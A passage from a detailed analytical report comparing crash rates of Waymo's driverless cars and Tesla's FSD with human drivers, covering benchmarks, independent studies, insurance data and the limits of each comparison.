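| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (another crash came first) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% |

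Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 16 Waymo crashes against 35 expected, in types such as head-on and backing collisions.

Intersection crashes account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. They made up 39% of the crashes expected of human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial check from outside the company. It compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars from every company that filed federal reports between 2021 and 2024 with the mix for human drivers, which requires no mileage data. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of all crashes must shrink. The study's results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a comparison of shares can't show whether any company's cars crash less often overall.

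Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction in the table, 48%, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The way researchers count these crashes probably explains why the reduction is so close to 50%. When one car runs into the back of another, both count as crashed vehicles, so about half of the human benchmark consists of drivers who were hit from behind. A car that never ran into anyone ahead, but was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, would therefore show a reduction of about 50%.

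The same reasoning limits how much Waymo's own behavior could be contributing to these crashes. A common suspicion is that robotaxis get hit from behind because they stop unexpectedly. If the benchmark is right and Waymo's cars never hit anyone in front, they were struck from behind about 4% more often than human drivers, or up to 28% more often if we allow for chance. If they sometimes did hit the car in front, they were struck less often than that. Waymo points out that its totals include any crash in which another vehicle hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road.

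The air bag data show the same pattern:

- Waymo's cars had 12 air bag crashes between vehicles at intersections, against 241 expected.
- They had 34 front-to-rear crashes with an air bag deployment, against 57 expected, a reduction of 41%.
- For secondary crashes (19 against 30) and head-on crashes (9 against 13), the difference is too small to be statistically significant.

These last three types account for 62 of Waymo's 80 air bag crashes. The other types together account for 18, which is 95% fewer than the 337 expected. The air bag usually deployed in the other vehicle. It deployed in the Waymo only about 13 times, a rate of 0.05 per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human drivers.

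### What could make the result look too good

#### Waymo's researchers judge Waymo's cars

Waymo employees chose the benchmarks, sorted the crashes and wrote the studies. If working for Waymo affected their choices, it probably did so in the company's favor. Waymo replies that its methods appeared in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data.

Peer review is a limited safeguard here, because reviewers assess the method and don't usually check the crash reports. Waymo's downloadable data matters more, and outsiders have used it. Comments from two readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, on the first release in September 2024 led to some of the changes in the next one. Waymo had been counting a crash as an injury crash only if the federal report gave the severity of the injury. Some reports listed the severity as "unknown" although their narratives mentioned an injury. Waymo now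 reads the narratives and counts these crashes too.

Waymo added eight crashes to its injury count in data through July 2024. In one of them, a minibike rider fell off just ahead of a Waymo in the next lane, and the empty minibike tumbled into the Waymo's path. The federal report listed no injuries because the fall, not the Waymo, had injured the rider. Waymo counted the crash anyway because a police database would have recorded an injury.

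#### Missing crashes and miles

Waymo supplies both its mileage and its crash reports, so an error in either could make its crash rate look too low. The company considers it highly unlikely that it has missed a crash with an injury or an air bag deployment. It must report all of these crashes, its cars' sensors detect even slight contact, and NHTSA can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. The $1,000 damage threshold that NHTSA introduced in 2025 doesn't affect these crashes, because it applies only to crashes without injuries.

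The gap is also too large for small reporting errors to explain. For Waymo's injury rate to match the human one, the company would have to be reporting fewer than one in five of its injury crashes or overstating its mileage more than fivefold.

#### Serious injuries that Waymo can't classify

The serious-injury result is more fragile. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report classifies it that way. When it can't get the report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" and leaves it out of the count. That favors Waymo, and with only three serious crashes on record, one more would lower the 95% figure to 93%.

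The way Waymo chooses which police reports to request may also bias the comparison. It requests them only when the federal report already lists a serious injury or a death. But police often code lesser injuries as incapacitating. If a federal report lists such an injury as moderate, Waymo doesn't request the police report and the crash isn't counted, while a similar crash between human drivers stays in the benchmark.

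Nobody has published an estimate of how often this happens. Blincoe and colleagues found that roughly two-thirds of "incapacitating" codes overstated the injury. If Waymo were missing two-thirds of its serious crashes, the true number would be nine, still 84% below the human benchmark.

#### Freeways

The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so any freeway miles in Waymo's total would make its crash rate look better than it should. Waymo says it has driven only a limited number of freeway miles so far and will report freeways separately from other roads when it has enough data.

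To estimate the largest effect this could have, suppose that a fifth of Waymo's miles were on freeways and that human drivers never had an injury crash there. The expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to 819 and the reduction from 82% to 78%, so the bias is small at present. More importantly, we can learn very little from the result about how safely the cars drive on freeways.

#### Time of day

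Waymo's benchmark isn't adjusted for the higher crash rates late at night. Waymo seems likely to do a larger share of its driving at night than people do, because taxis take people home from bars and restaurants. If so, the benchmark crash rate is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo says it is looking for data to correct for this.

#### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but a Waymo on its way to pick someone up is empty. This lowers Waymo's injury rate without making its driving better. Waymo accepts that empty cars are part of the benefit, but replies that its count includes people outside the car and that air bags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Air bag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82%, so empty cars probably don't explain much of the result.

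#### Adding up the doubts

If we remove the correction for unreported injuries, undo the location adjustment and make the extreme assumption about freeways, human drivers would have had about 432 injury crashes. Waymo's 183 would still be 58% fewer. There are good reasons to make both adjustments, so the true reduction is probably much closer to Waymo's estimate than to 58%. The size of the reduction depends on the choices Waymo's researchers made, but the finding of fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on any single one of them.

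### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have measured the effect of new safety technology on crashes for decades. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, explains why automated driving is harder to assess than earlier technology. The system controls the whole driving task, and each service drives in different places and at different times. A poorly chosen human benchmark can therefore make a service look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

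Researchers from universities, insurers and the automated vehicle industry met for two days in January 2024 to agree on good practice. The result was the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, described in IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). The checklist applies to retrospective studies, which examine crashes that have already happened, rather than to simulations or tests before a launch. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) contains fifteen recommendations on study quality, transparency and the interpretation of results.

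The checklist mainly requires that the automated and human data match. Both need the same definition of a crash and the same measure of exposure, and the comparison should account for geography, road type and operating conditions. The checklist is meant to improve the studies and to help non-specialists judge them. For example, a reader could use it to reject a comparison of a company's air bag deployment crashes with all police-reported human crashes, or of its freeway driving with a national average for all roads.

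Waymo says it designed its comparison to comply with the checklist, and it assessed its own compliance in an appendix to the 2025 study. The comparison follows the recommendations closely on crash definitions, vehicle types and location, but less completely on operating conditions, because Waymo can't adjust for the time of day.

The checklist is not fully independent of the company, however. Its lead author works for Waymo, as did three of the other fourteen authors, and two more worked for Cruise. The others included researchers from IIHS, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, which makes it less likely that one company shaped the rules to suit itself. The checklist is also becoming an international standard, but so far Waymo itself has judged whether its work meets it.

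Following the checklist doesn't remove the uncertainty in the benchmark either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* makes the general point that more data improve an evaluation only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim. If Waymo drives another 271 million miles at the same crash rate, the range that allows for chance in its injury result will narrow from 79–85% to about 80–84%. But the human benchmark will still include a national estimate of unreported crashes that may not fit San Francisco, where more than half of the expected crashes are.

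## Do outside analyses agree with Waymo?

Outside analyses agree that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Most found a reduction of about 60% to 90%, depending on which crashes they counted. An opinion piece in Streetsblog (April 2026) objected that all ten people who wrote Waymo's safety research worked for the company. Three months later IIHS, the insurers' research group, published its own comparison.

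These analyses are only partly independent of Waymo. The company supplies the mileage for every crash rate anyone calculates for its cars, and it writes the crash reports that most of the researchers use.

### How IIHS decided which crashes to count

The study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. During that period, companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers report only some of their crashes to the police. Waymo adjusts for this difference by raising its estimate of the human crash rate. The IIHS team instead removed minor crashes from the automated cars' record.

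The team started with 1,692 records, which described only 977 separate incidents. For example, Cruise and its owner General Motors had both filed a report on each Cruise crash. The team then dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They dropped two more because the reports had too little detail to judge, which left 736 crashes.

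The researchers read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its side. They ignored the cost of the sensors because a light bump can break one. They always counted crashes in which an air bag went off, but usually not those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and if they didn't, all three discussed it.

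They judged 80 of the 736 crashes to be reportable and another 79 to be possibly reportable. They counted both groups, or 22% of the total. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of those 89 happened with no driver in the car.

This judgment has a large effect on the result. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymos, over about 50 million miles. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Counting only the 64 that the researchers judged reportable gives 1.28, which is 68% below the human rate. Waymo would only match the human rate if about 200 of its crashes were reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers found.

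The team also checked its judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. It found them in 68% of the crashes it had called reportable, 42% of those it had called possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues concluded that their count was probably too high, because police apparently never learned of many of the crashes it included. But 16% of the excluded crashes is about 92, so police were involved in roughly 180 crashes overall, slightly more than the 159 the study counted.

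If driverless Waymos followed the same pattern, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the reduction would be 59% instead of 68%. The reduction may be larger than 59%, because officers who come to a crash don't always file a report.

### Results by city

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference | Range due to chance |
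|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more | 87% fewer to 3.7 times as many |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result because Waymo had only two crashes there, over a distance in which human drivers would average 1.9. Its cars have since driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and, according to the company's own data, have had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would.

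The overall figure has a small flaw, because Phoenix accounts for a smaller share of the human miles than of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city lowers the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

Waymo's cars had 14 crashes with a known injury, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% below the rate of 1.49 for human drivers. The federal reports don't include the injury severity for another seven Waymo crashes. If someone was hurt in each of them, the reduction would be 72%.

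The study also bears on whether robotaxis get hit from behind because they brake unexpectedly. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, about 40% less often than human drivers are rear-ended. The uncertainty range runs from 65% fewer to 3% more, so there may have been no reduction, but a large increase is unlikely. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice, where human drivers would have done so about 22 times.

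### Why the figures differ from Waymo's

The 68% covers every crash worth reporting to the police, while Waymo's headline figure of 82% covers only crashes with an injury. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 81%, nearly the same as Waymo, using a different method. Waymo counts any injury in its federal reports and adds 47% to the human rate for unreported injuries, while Teoh and colleagues count only the injury crashes that a person would probably report and leave the human rate unadjusted. The close match suggests that Waymo's large reduction doesn't depend on its correction for underreporting.

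The IIHS study covers software from 2024 and earlier, while Waymo's data run to June 2026 and include more than five times as many miles. The IIHS result therefore can't confirm Waymo's record since 2024.

The biggest disagreement is over how often human drivers crash in San Francisco. To compare the two sets of human injury rates, we can remove Waymo's 47% correction:

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo, without its correction | Teoh and colleagues |
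|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two teams agree almost exactly on Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's figure for San Francisco is 3.6 times the IIHS figure. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city. Waymo uses the crash rate for the city alone and gives more weight to the streets its cars use, so its benchmark is probably closer to the conditions they face.

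If we put the lower rate into Waymo's calculation and keep its usual 47% correction, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 625, and the reduction falls from 82% to 71%. The true reduction is probably well above 71%, since driving in the city is riskier than driving in its suburbs.

The 35% reduction in San Francisco also looks low because it includes minor crashes. California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which lowers the human rate there. More than half of the human crashes in the IIHS data for San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Waymo's cars had five injury crashes in San Francisco, against about 20 expected, a reduction of 75%.

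IIHS did not calculate separate rates for air bag deployments or serious injuries, so it did not test Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Its data do raise a question about that claim, because at least one serious-injury crash seems to be missing from Waymo's count. Federal reports list a serious injury in two driverless Waymo crashes before the end of 2024. Waymo counts only three serious or fatal crashes through June 2026, and two of those appear to be the fatal crashes of 2025, which leaves room for only one of the two earlier crashes.

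The likely reason is that Waymo uses the police officer's injury code, which doesn't always match the severity in the federal report.

### Which crashes are missing from the mix

*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Doyeon Jang, compares the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, so it needs no mileage data. It uses 828 automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' accounts of their crashes into the national sample's categories. Because the right cutoff for a reportable crash is uncertain, Jang repeated the analysis with several cutoffs and accepted a difference only if it appeared with all of them.

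Two types of crash made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the automated share was 23% to 46% of the human share. If these made up 10 of every 100 human crashes, they would make up only two to five of every 100 automated ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the automated share was 19% to 56% of the human share.

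The single-vehicle result is more secure than the turning result. The language model matched the companies' coded crash types only 74% of the time, but it tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its mistakes makes the difference larger. Jang had no coded data for checking the turning crashes this way. A rough check using only the movements companies had recorded supported the turning result until Jang adjusted the human data to match the conditions in which automated cars drive.

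Jang compared how often vehicles in rear-end crashes hit the one ahead with how often they were hit from behind. The two numbers are equal for human drivers as a group, because every two-car rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. Automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind (range: once per 20 to once per four). The ratio was similar when Waymo was excluded, at about one to seven, but there were too few crashes to be confident about the other companies.

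Jang's method assumes that automated cars aren't unusually likely to be hit. If they brake abruptly and cause other vehicles to hit them, the ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang found no sign of this, since the automated cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles.

Jang also found that towing can be a misleading sign of a serious crash in the federal data. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Damage can't explain the difference, because the automated car is usually the one that gets hit, often while standing still. Companies send a tow truck whenever a car can't continue driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When every tow was counted, automated cars seemed to have more than ten times the human share of serious backing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the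 other vehicle, no serious backing crashes remained.

### The empty-car effect

Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in their crash count were empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. No injuries were reported in 25 of those 31 crashes (81%), compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers on board (55%).

Jang measured how much this affects the comparison with human drivers:

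| Crashes | Share with an injury |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 65.6% |
| All driverless cars | 28.1% |
| Driverless cars with passengers | 43.8% |
| Empty driverless cars | 13.8% |

The gap between human drivers and all driverless cars is 37.5 percentage points. It narrows to 21.8 points when only driverless cars with passengers are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap.

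Jang's 42% concerns how often someone gets hurt once a crash has happened, so it isn't the share of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes that empty cars explain. Most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. As a rough test, if Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often as its occupied ones, its 183 injury crashes through June 2026 would have risen to about 285, still 72% below the human benchmark.

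The adjustment has its own problem, because trips with passengers may be on different roads and at different times from empty ones. Waymo counts empty cars as a real benefit, but Teoh and colleagues note that added traffic from robotaxis could cancel out that benefit.

### What insurance claims show

Swiss Re's study with Waymo found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. This check uses insurance claims, so it does not rely on a researcher's reading of crash reports.

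According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, these percentages come from nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. Drivers in general would have had about 75 and 25, respectively. Under the Poisson formula, the reduction could plausibly be from 77% to 95% for property-damage claims and from 71% to 99% for injury claims.

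The study isn't fully independent. Waymo published it, and four of its six authors co-wrote the 2023 paper by Kusano and colleagues as Waymo employees.

The study counts only claims that other people made against the driver or operator, so it is closer to measuring blame than involvement in crashes. This probably explains why its reductions are larger than the 68% that IIHS found.

The IIHS data allow a rough comparison. Teoh and colleagues judged that a Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause of 10 of the company's 64 crashes. If one driver was mainly responsible for each human crash, people would have caused roughly 108 crashes over the same distance. Waymo's figure is about 91% lower, close to the insurance result.

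The agreement is encouraging, but the IIHS researchers relied on accounts written by Waymo, which has a stake in how the crashes are described. Jang's study shows that this can matter. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model reading the companies' accounts identified only seven of them. The insurance claims don't have this problem.

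Neither kind of evidence automatically applies to a new city or a new company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* estimates how much an insurer should rely on Waymo's record in a particular city rather than its average elsewhere. Even with 116 million miles of data, the city's own record received only 12% to 46% of the weight.

### Studies that disagree

Critics of self-driving cars often cite an earlier study, by Abdel-Aty and Ding in 2024. It matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California under similar conditions. According to Jang's summary, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

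The turning result seems to contradict the evidence that Waymo avoids crashes at intersections, but the 2024 study included driver assistance, where a person is supposed to be watching the road, while Jang's main results cover only driverless cars. Jang also compared types of crash rather than the chance of having one, and did not try to reconcile the two findings. The IIHS study can't settle the question of dawn and dusk because it grouped them with daylight.

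The most direct challenge to Waymo came in July 2026, from researchers at Hunter College in New York and the campaign group Open Plans. They claimed that Waymo's cars were in crashes causing death or serious injury 1.5 times as often per mile as New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. The local news site Gothamist described the report in Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026).

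The claim rested on three Waymo crashes across the country. At the crash rate of New York's for-hire drivers, Waymo's cars would have had about two, and chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. Miller (2026) pointed out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three was the San Francisco crash in which a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo.

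The researchers then retracted the comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data on serious crashes by for-hire drivers. Nessen's *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (2026) reports that, in their revised version, Waymo had 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than those drivers, and 62% fewer injury crashes.

The revised study is by critics of robotaxis and compares Waymo with professional drivers, whom they consider safer than ordinary ones. But it compares Waymo's record in other cities with human driving in New York, where Waymo has only tested with a person behind the wheel. The 62% figure therefore can't be used to predict how Waymo would perform there. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but says the cars need to drive more miles in more conditions.

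Other critics accept the comparison with human drivers but consider it too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reported the IIHS result and argued that being safer than human drivers is still "an unlivable standard".

### Why nobody can score the other companies

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, so researchers can count the other companies' crashes but can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Zoox's crash rate would match the human rate if it had driven about 2.5 million miles, but it would be about 75% lower if it had driven 10 million miles and more than twice as high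 if it had driven 1 million.

Researchers would face other problems even if they had the mileage data. Waymo records "none" as the driver of its driverless cars, but Cruise recorded a remote operator. Jang found that keeping only the crashes marked "none" leaves 455 from Waymo and one from another company. The federal form also doesn't separate remote driving from remote assistance, so researchers can't tell from it whether a person was steering. Companies black out parts of nearly all their crash accounts, and sometimes the whole account.

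Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car. They also want one record per crash and the same injury codes that police use. They warn that reading every crash account by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage reporting.

Outside researchers could calculate crash rates in San Francisco because companies there had to report their driverless miles to the state. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, combined those miles with crash reports. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its later commercial one, about four times Waymo's rate. Waymo's figure came from only about 14 crashes, too few to show whether its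 rate differed from the Uber drivers', but the gap between Waymo and Cruise was much too large to be due to chance.

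## What do Tesla's miles per collision show?

Tesla's crash figures come from two fleets that differ in who is driving. One consists of privately owned cars, in which millions of owners can use FSD (Supervised). The other is Tesla's small robotaxi service, which started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car. Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026.

The supervised figures show that people using FSD have fewer serious crashes per mile than people driving similar Teslas by hand. The real advantage is probably much smaller than Tesla advertises, and these figures can't show how well the software would drive alone. The robotaxi record could eventually show that, but so far it is consistent with a crash rate well below the human rate or about twice that rate.

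### How Tesla counts a major collision

Tesla's cars report crashes to the company automatically. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman explains how Tesla classified them in its November 2025 safety report. A crash counts as major mainly when an air bag or another single-use safety device deploys. It counts as an FSD crash if FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

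Tesla also counts minor collisions, but a scrape in a parking lot would probably not qualify. In *Article 39*, its 2026 case to European regulators for approving FSD, Tesla's example of a low-severity collision is one in which the air bags nearly deployed.

The newest complete figures date from February 2026 and cover the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). "Active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking.

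| | Major collisions | Miles | Per million miles | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 4.4 billion | 0.19 | 5.3 million |
| Driven by hand, with active safety | 16,000 | 35 billion | 0.46 | 2.2 million |
| Driven by hand, without active safety | 250 | 214 million | 1.17 | 855,000 |
| "US average" | 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 1.5 | 660,000 |

With 830 collisions, the margin of error on the FSD rate is only about 7%, so any serious error must come from how Tesla chose the crashes, the miles and the baselines.

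Tesla prefers to advertise the comparison with the US average, which shows an eightfold difference in these figures. By October 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla.

Most of the eightfold gap exists without FSD. People driving newer Teslas by hand have less than a third as many major collisions per mile as the US average. Using FSD cuts the rate by a further factor of 2.4.

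### Problems with the "US average"

Koopman's main objection is that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have, so almost any new car would compare well with it. To find out what FSD adds, we have to compare Teslas with FSD on to Teslas with FSD off.

Tesla also uses different definitions of a crash for its own cars and for the US average. It built the US average from a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, dividing the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles that all American vehicles drove. Tesla chose this sample because most police-reported crashes only damage property and are much milder than its own major collisions.

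But many cars need a tow even though no air bag fired. Koopman points out that these crashes count in the baseline but not in Tesla's own total, and Tesla doesn't seem to correct for this. The baseline also includes cars that drove away unharmed from crashes in which the other car needed towing. This kind of choice can matter a lot, since Waymo's human benchmark for air bag crashes is about 50% higher when it counts air bags in any vehicle instead of only the driver's own.

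Tesla's oldest cars lack active safety features and are about as old as the average American car, yet by Tesla's figures they have 23% fewer major collisions per mile than the US average. Their owners may be better drivers or live in safer places, but part of the difference could also come from the mismatch in definitions.

Tesla had no federal data that split the US average between highways and other roads the way its own data do, so it used the split from its hand-driven cars. It also used those cars to estimate a US average for minor collisions. Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions could raise or lower the US average.

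### Tesla with FSD on against Tesla with FSD off

Tesla answers these objections by saying that the comparison within its own fleet is the "most direct and statistically valid" one, because the cars and the crash-recording system are the same. It says the US average merely reinforces that result.

Comparing FSD with hand-driven Teslas that have active safety features is a good answer to the objections about old cars and towing. In the February figures, FSD had 59% fewer major collisions than those Teslas. However, the comparison doesn't account for the possibility that people use FSD on easier trips.

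Tesla's submission to European regulators shows that they do, at least by type of road. The mileage shares below are for North America in 2025, and the FSD figures cover cars with Tesla's newer computer. The highway reduction comes from the November 2025 figures Koopman quotes, of 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 5 million without.

| | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | Major collisions with FSD |
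|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 44% fewer |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 50% fewer |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 40% fewer |

The mix of roads matters because Tesla's hand-driven cars, by the company's own figures, have major collisions about three times as often off the highway as on it. If those cars had driven the same mix of roads as the FSD cars, their rate would have been about 0.38 per million miles instead of 0.46, and the reduction with FSD would be about 50% instead of 59%.

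The mix of roads is also changing. Motorhead reports that city and other non-highway driving grew from 36% of FSD miles in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 one. That shift would raise the overall collision rate by about 5% even if FSD drove as well as before on every type of road.

An average of about 50% still doesn't account for differences within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It tells the regulators to read the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

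Koopman gives examples of how this could favor FSD. The software reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for people, so those miles count as hand-driven. Owners who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more careful than those who don't. Koopman estimates that FSD had driven only about 2,200 miles for each American car equipped with it, so owners were using it for a small part of their driving.

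The reduction is also smallest on local streets, where FSD does only 4% of its driving. Those streets have parked cars, pedestrians and driveways, much like the places where a robotaxi picks people up.

### Five seconds or thirty

A driver who sees trouble may switch FSD off and then crash. Tesla counts the crash against FSD if the driver switched it off in the five seconds before impact, a window that Tesla says gives drivers time to notice a hazard and take control. The federal Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30.

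Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, so the shorter window leaves out some crashes that FSD helped to cause. If 100 crashes fell between the two limits, counting them would raise the FSD crash rate by 12%. It would take more than 1,000 to remove FSD's advantage over manually driven cars, with the mix of roads unchanged. Tesla doesn't publish how many crashes fall between the limits.

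Tesla's count may miss some crashes because the impact destroyed the equipment that reports them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it received no data for this reason. The missing crashes would tend to be the worst ones, though crashes of Teslas driven by hand can go unreported in the same way. In August 2025 NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was sending its federal crash reports on time. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that the inquiry covers 2.6 million vehicles.

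### A check against federal crash reports

The federal crash reports offer a rough check on Tesla's total. Motorhead counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an air bag deployment between January and September 2026, 536 on highways and 414 on other roads. Highway crashes had risen 160% in a year, and crashes on other roads had risen 186%.

These increases are less alarming given that FSD mileage was growing too. Tesla owners drove more than 20 million miles a day with FSD in early 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada. At that pace, they would have driven about 5.5 billion miles in nine months, which works out to one air bag crash every 5.7 million miles, close to Tesla's own figure of 5.3 million.

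The federal count should be the larger of the two because it uses the 30-second window and includes crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, whose miles are not part of the 5.5 billion. Tesla's safety report therefore seems unlikely to leave out a large share of the air bag crashes that the company has reported to NHTSA. The check can't detect crashes that Tesla never learned about.

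Tesla's safety report gives no separate figure for deaths. According to Koopman, the company explains that a car's computer can't record whether somebody died. Koopman replies that Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA anyway and could also use its own insurance records.

In federal reports, Tesla listed a record 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). At 20 million miles a day, FSD cars would have driven about 620 million miles that month. Average American vehicles would be in about nine fatal crashes over that distance, so four is not high. But this isn't good evidence that FSD prevents deaths, because these are newer cars that do most of their driving on highways.

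### The European evidence

Tesla gave European regulators two kinds of evidence from European roads. The first is 793,000 miles that its engineers supervised in eight countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". That distance is too short to show much about serious crashes. At their American rate, hand-driven Teslas with active safety features would average only 0.36 major collisions over that distance and would have none 70% of the time. Even cars that crashed at Tesla's figure for the US average would have none about 30% of the time. The wording also leaves out any collision that Tesla blamed on someone else, although its American figures include these.

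The other evidence comes from fixed routes in six cities, where Tesla recorded more than 230,000 encounters with things such as traffic lights and crosswalks. FSD passed more than 99% of these tests, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events. FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed about 77, or one in 90.

These tests are useful because Tesla sorted the results by weather and time of day, which it can't do for customers' cars. But Tesla decided what counted as a pass, and we can't convert a pass rate into a crash rate without knowing how dangerous the failures were.

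### Why a supervised car doesn't measure the software

All the figures so far describe cars driven jointly by a person and software. A dangerous mistake by the software leads to a crash only if the person fails to correct it, so very different software can produce the same crash record.

If the software would have a major collision every 530,000 miles without a driver, and the driver prevents nine out of ten, the supervised car has one every 5.3 million miles, which is Tesla's figure. The result is the same if the software would have one every 53,000 miles and the driver prevents 99 out of 100. Without a driver, the first system would have major collisions somewhat more often than Tesla's figure for the US average, and the second about 12 times as often.

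To distinguish between them, we would need to know how many collisions drivers prevent, which the volunteer trackers can't show.

Tesla makes a similar point in its European submission. It argues that regulators shouldn't judge FSD only by how it performs maneuvers, because the collision figures also reflect driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over. That is a reasonable argument for approving a driver-assistance system, but it also means that Tesla can't use the same figures to show that the car is ready to drive alone.

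Drivers can also fail to supervise the system. Koopman cites reports of drunk people relying on FSD to get home, and argues that it stays on even when drivers are inattentive. As the software improves, drivers may pay less attention, so we can't assume they will keep catching the same share of its mistakes.

### Are Tesla's robotaxis four times worse than people?

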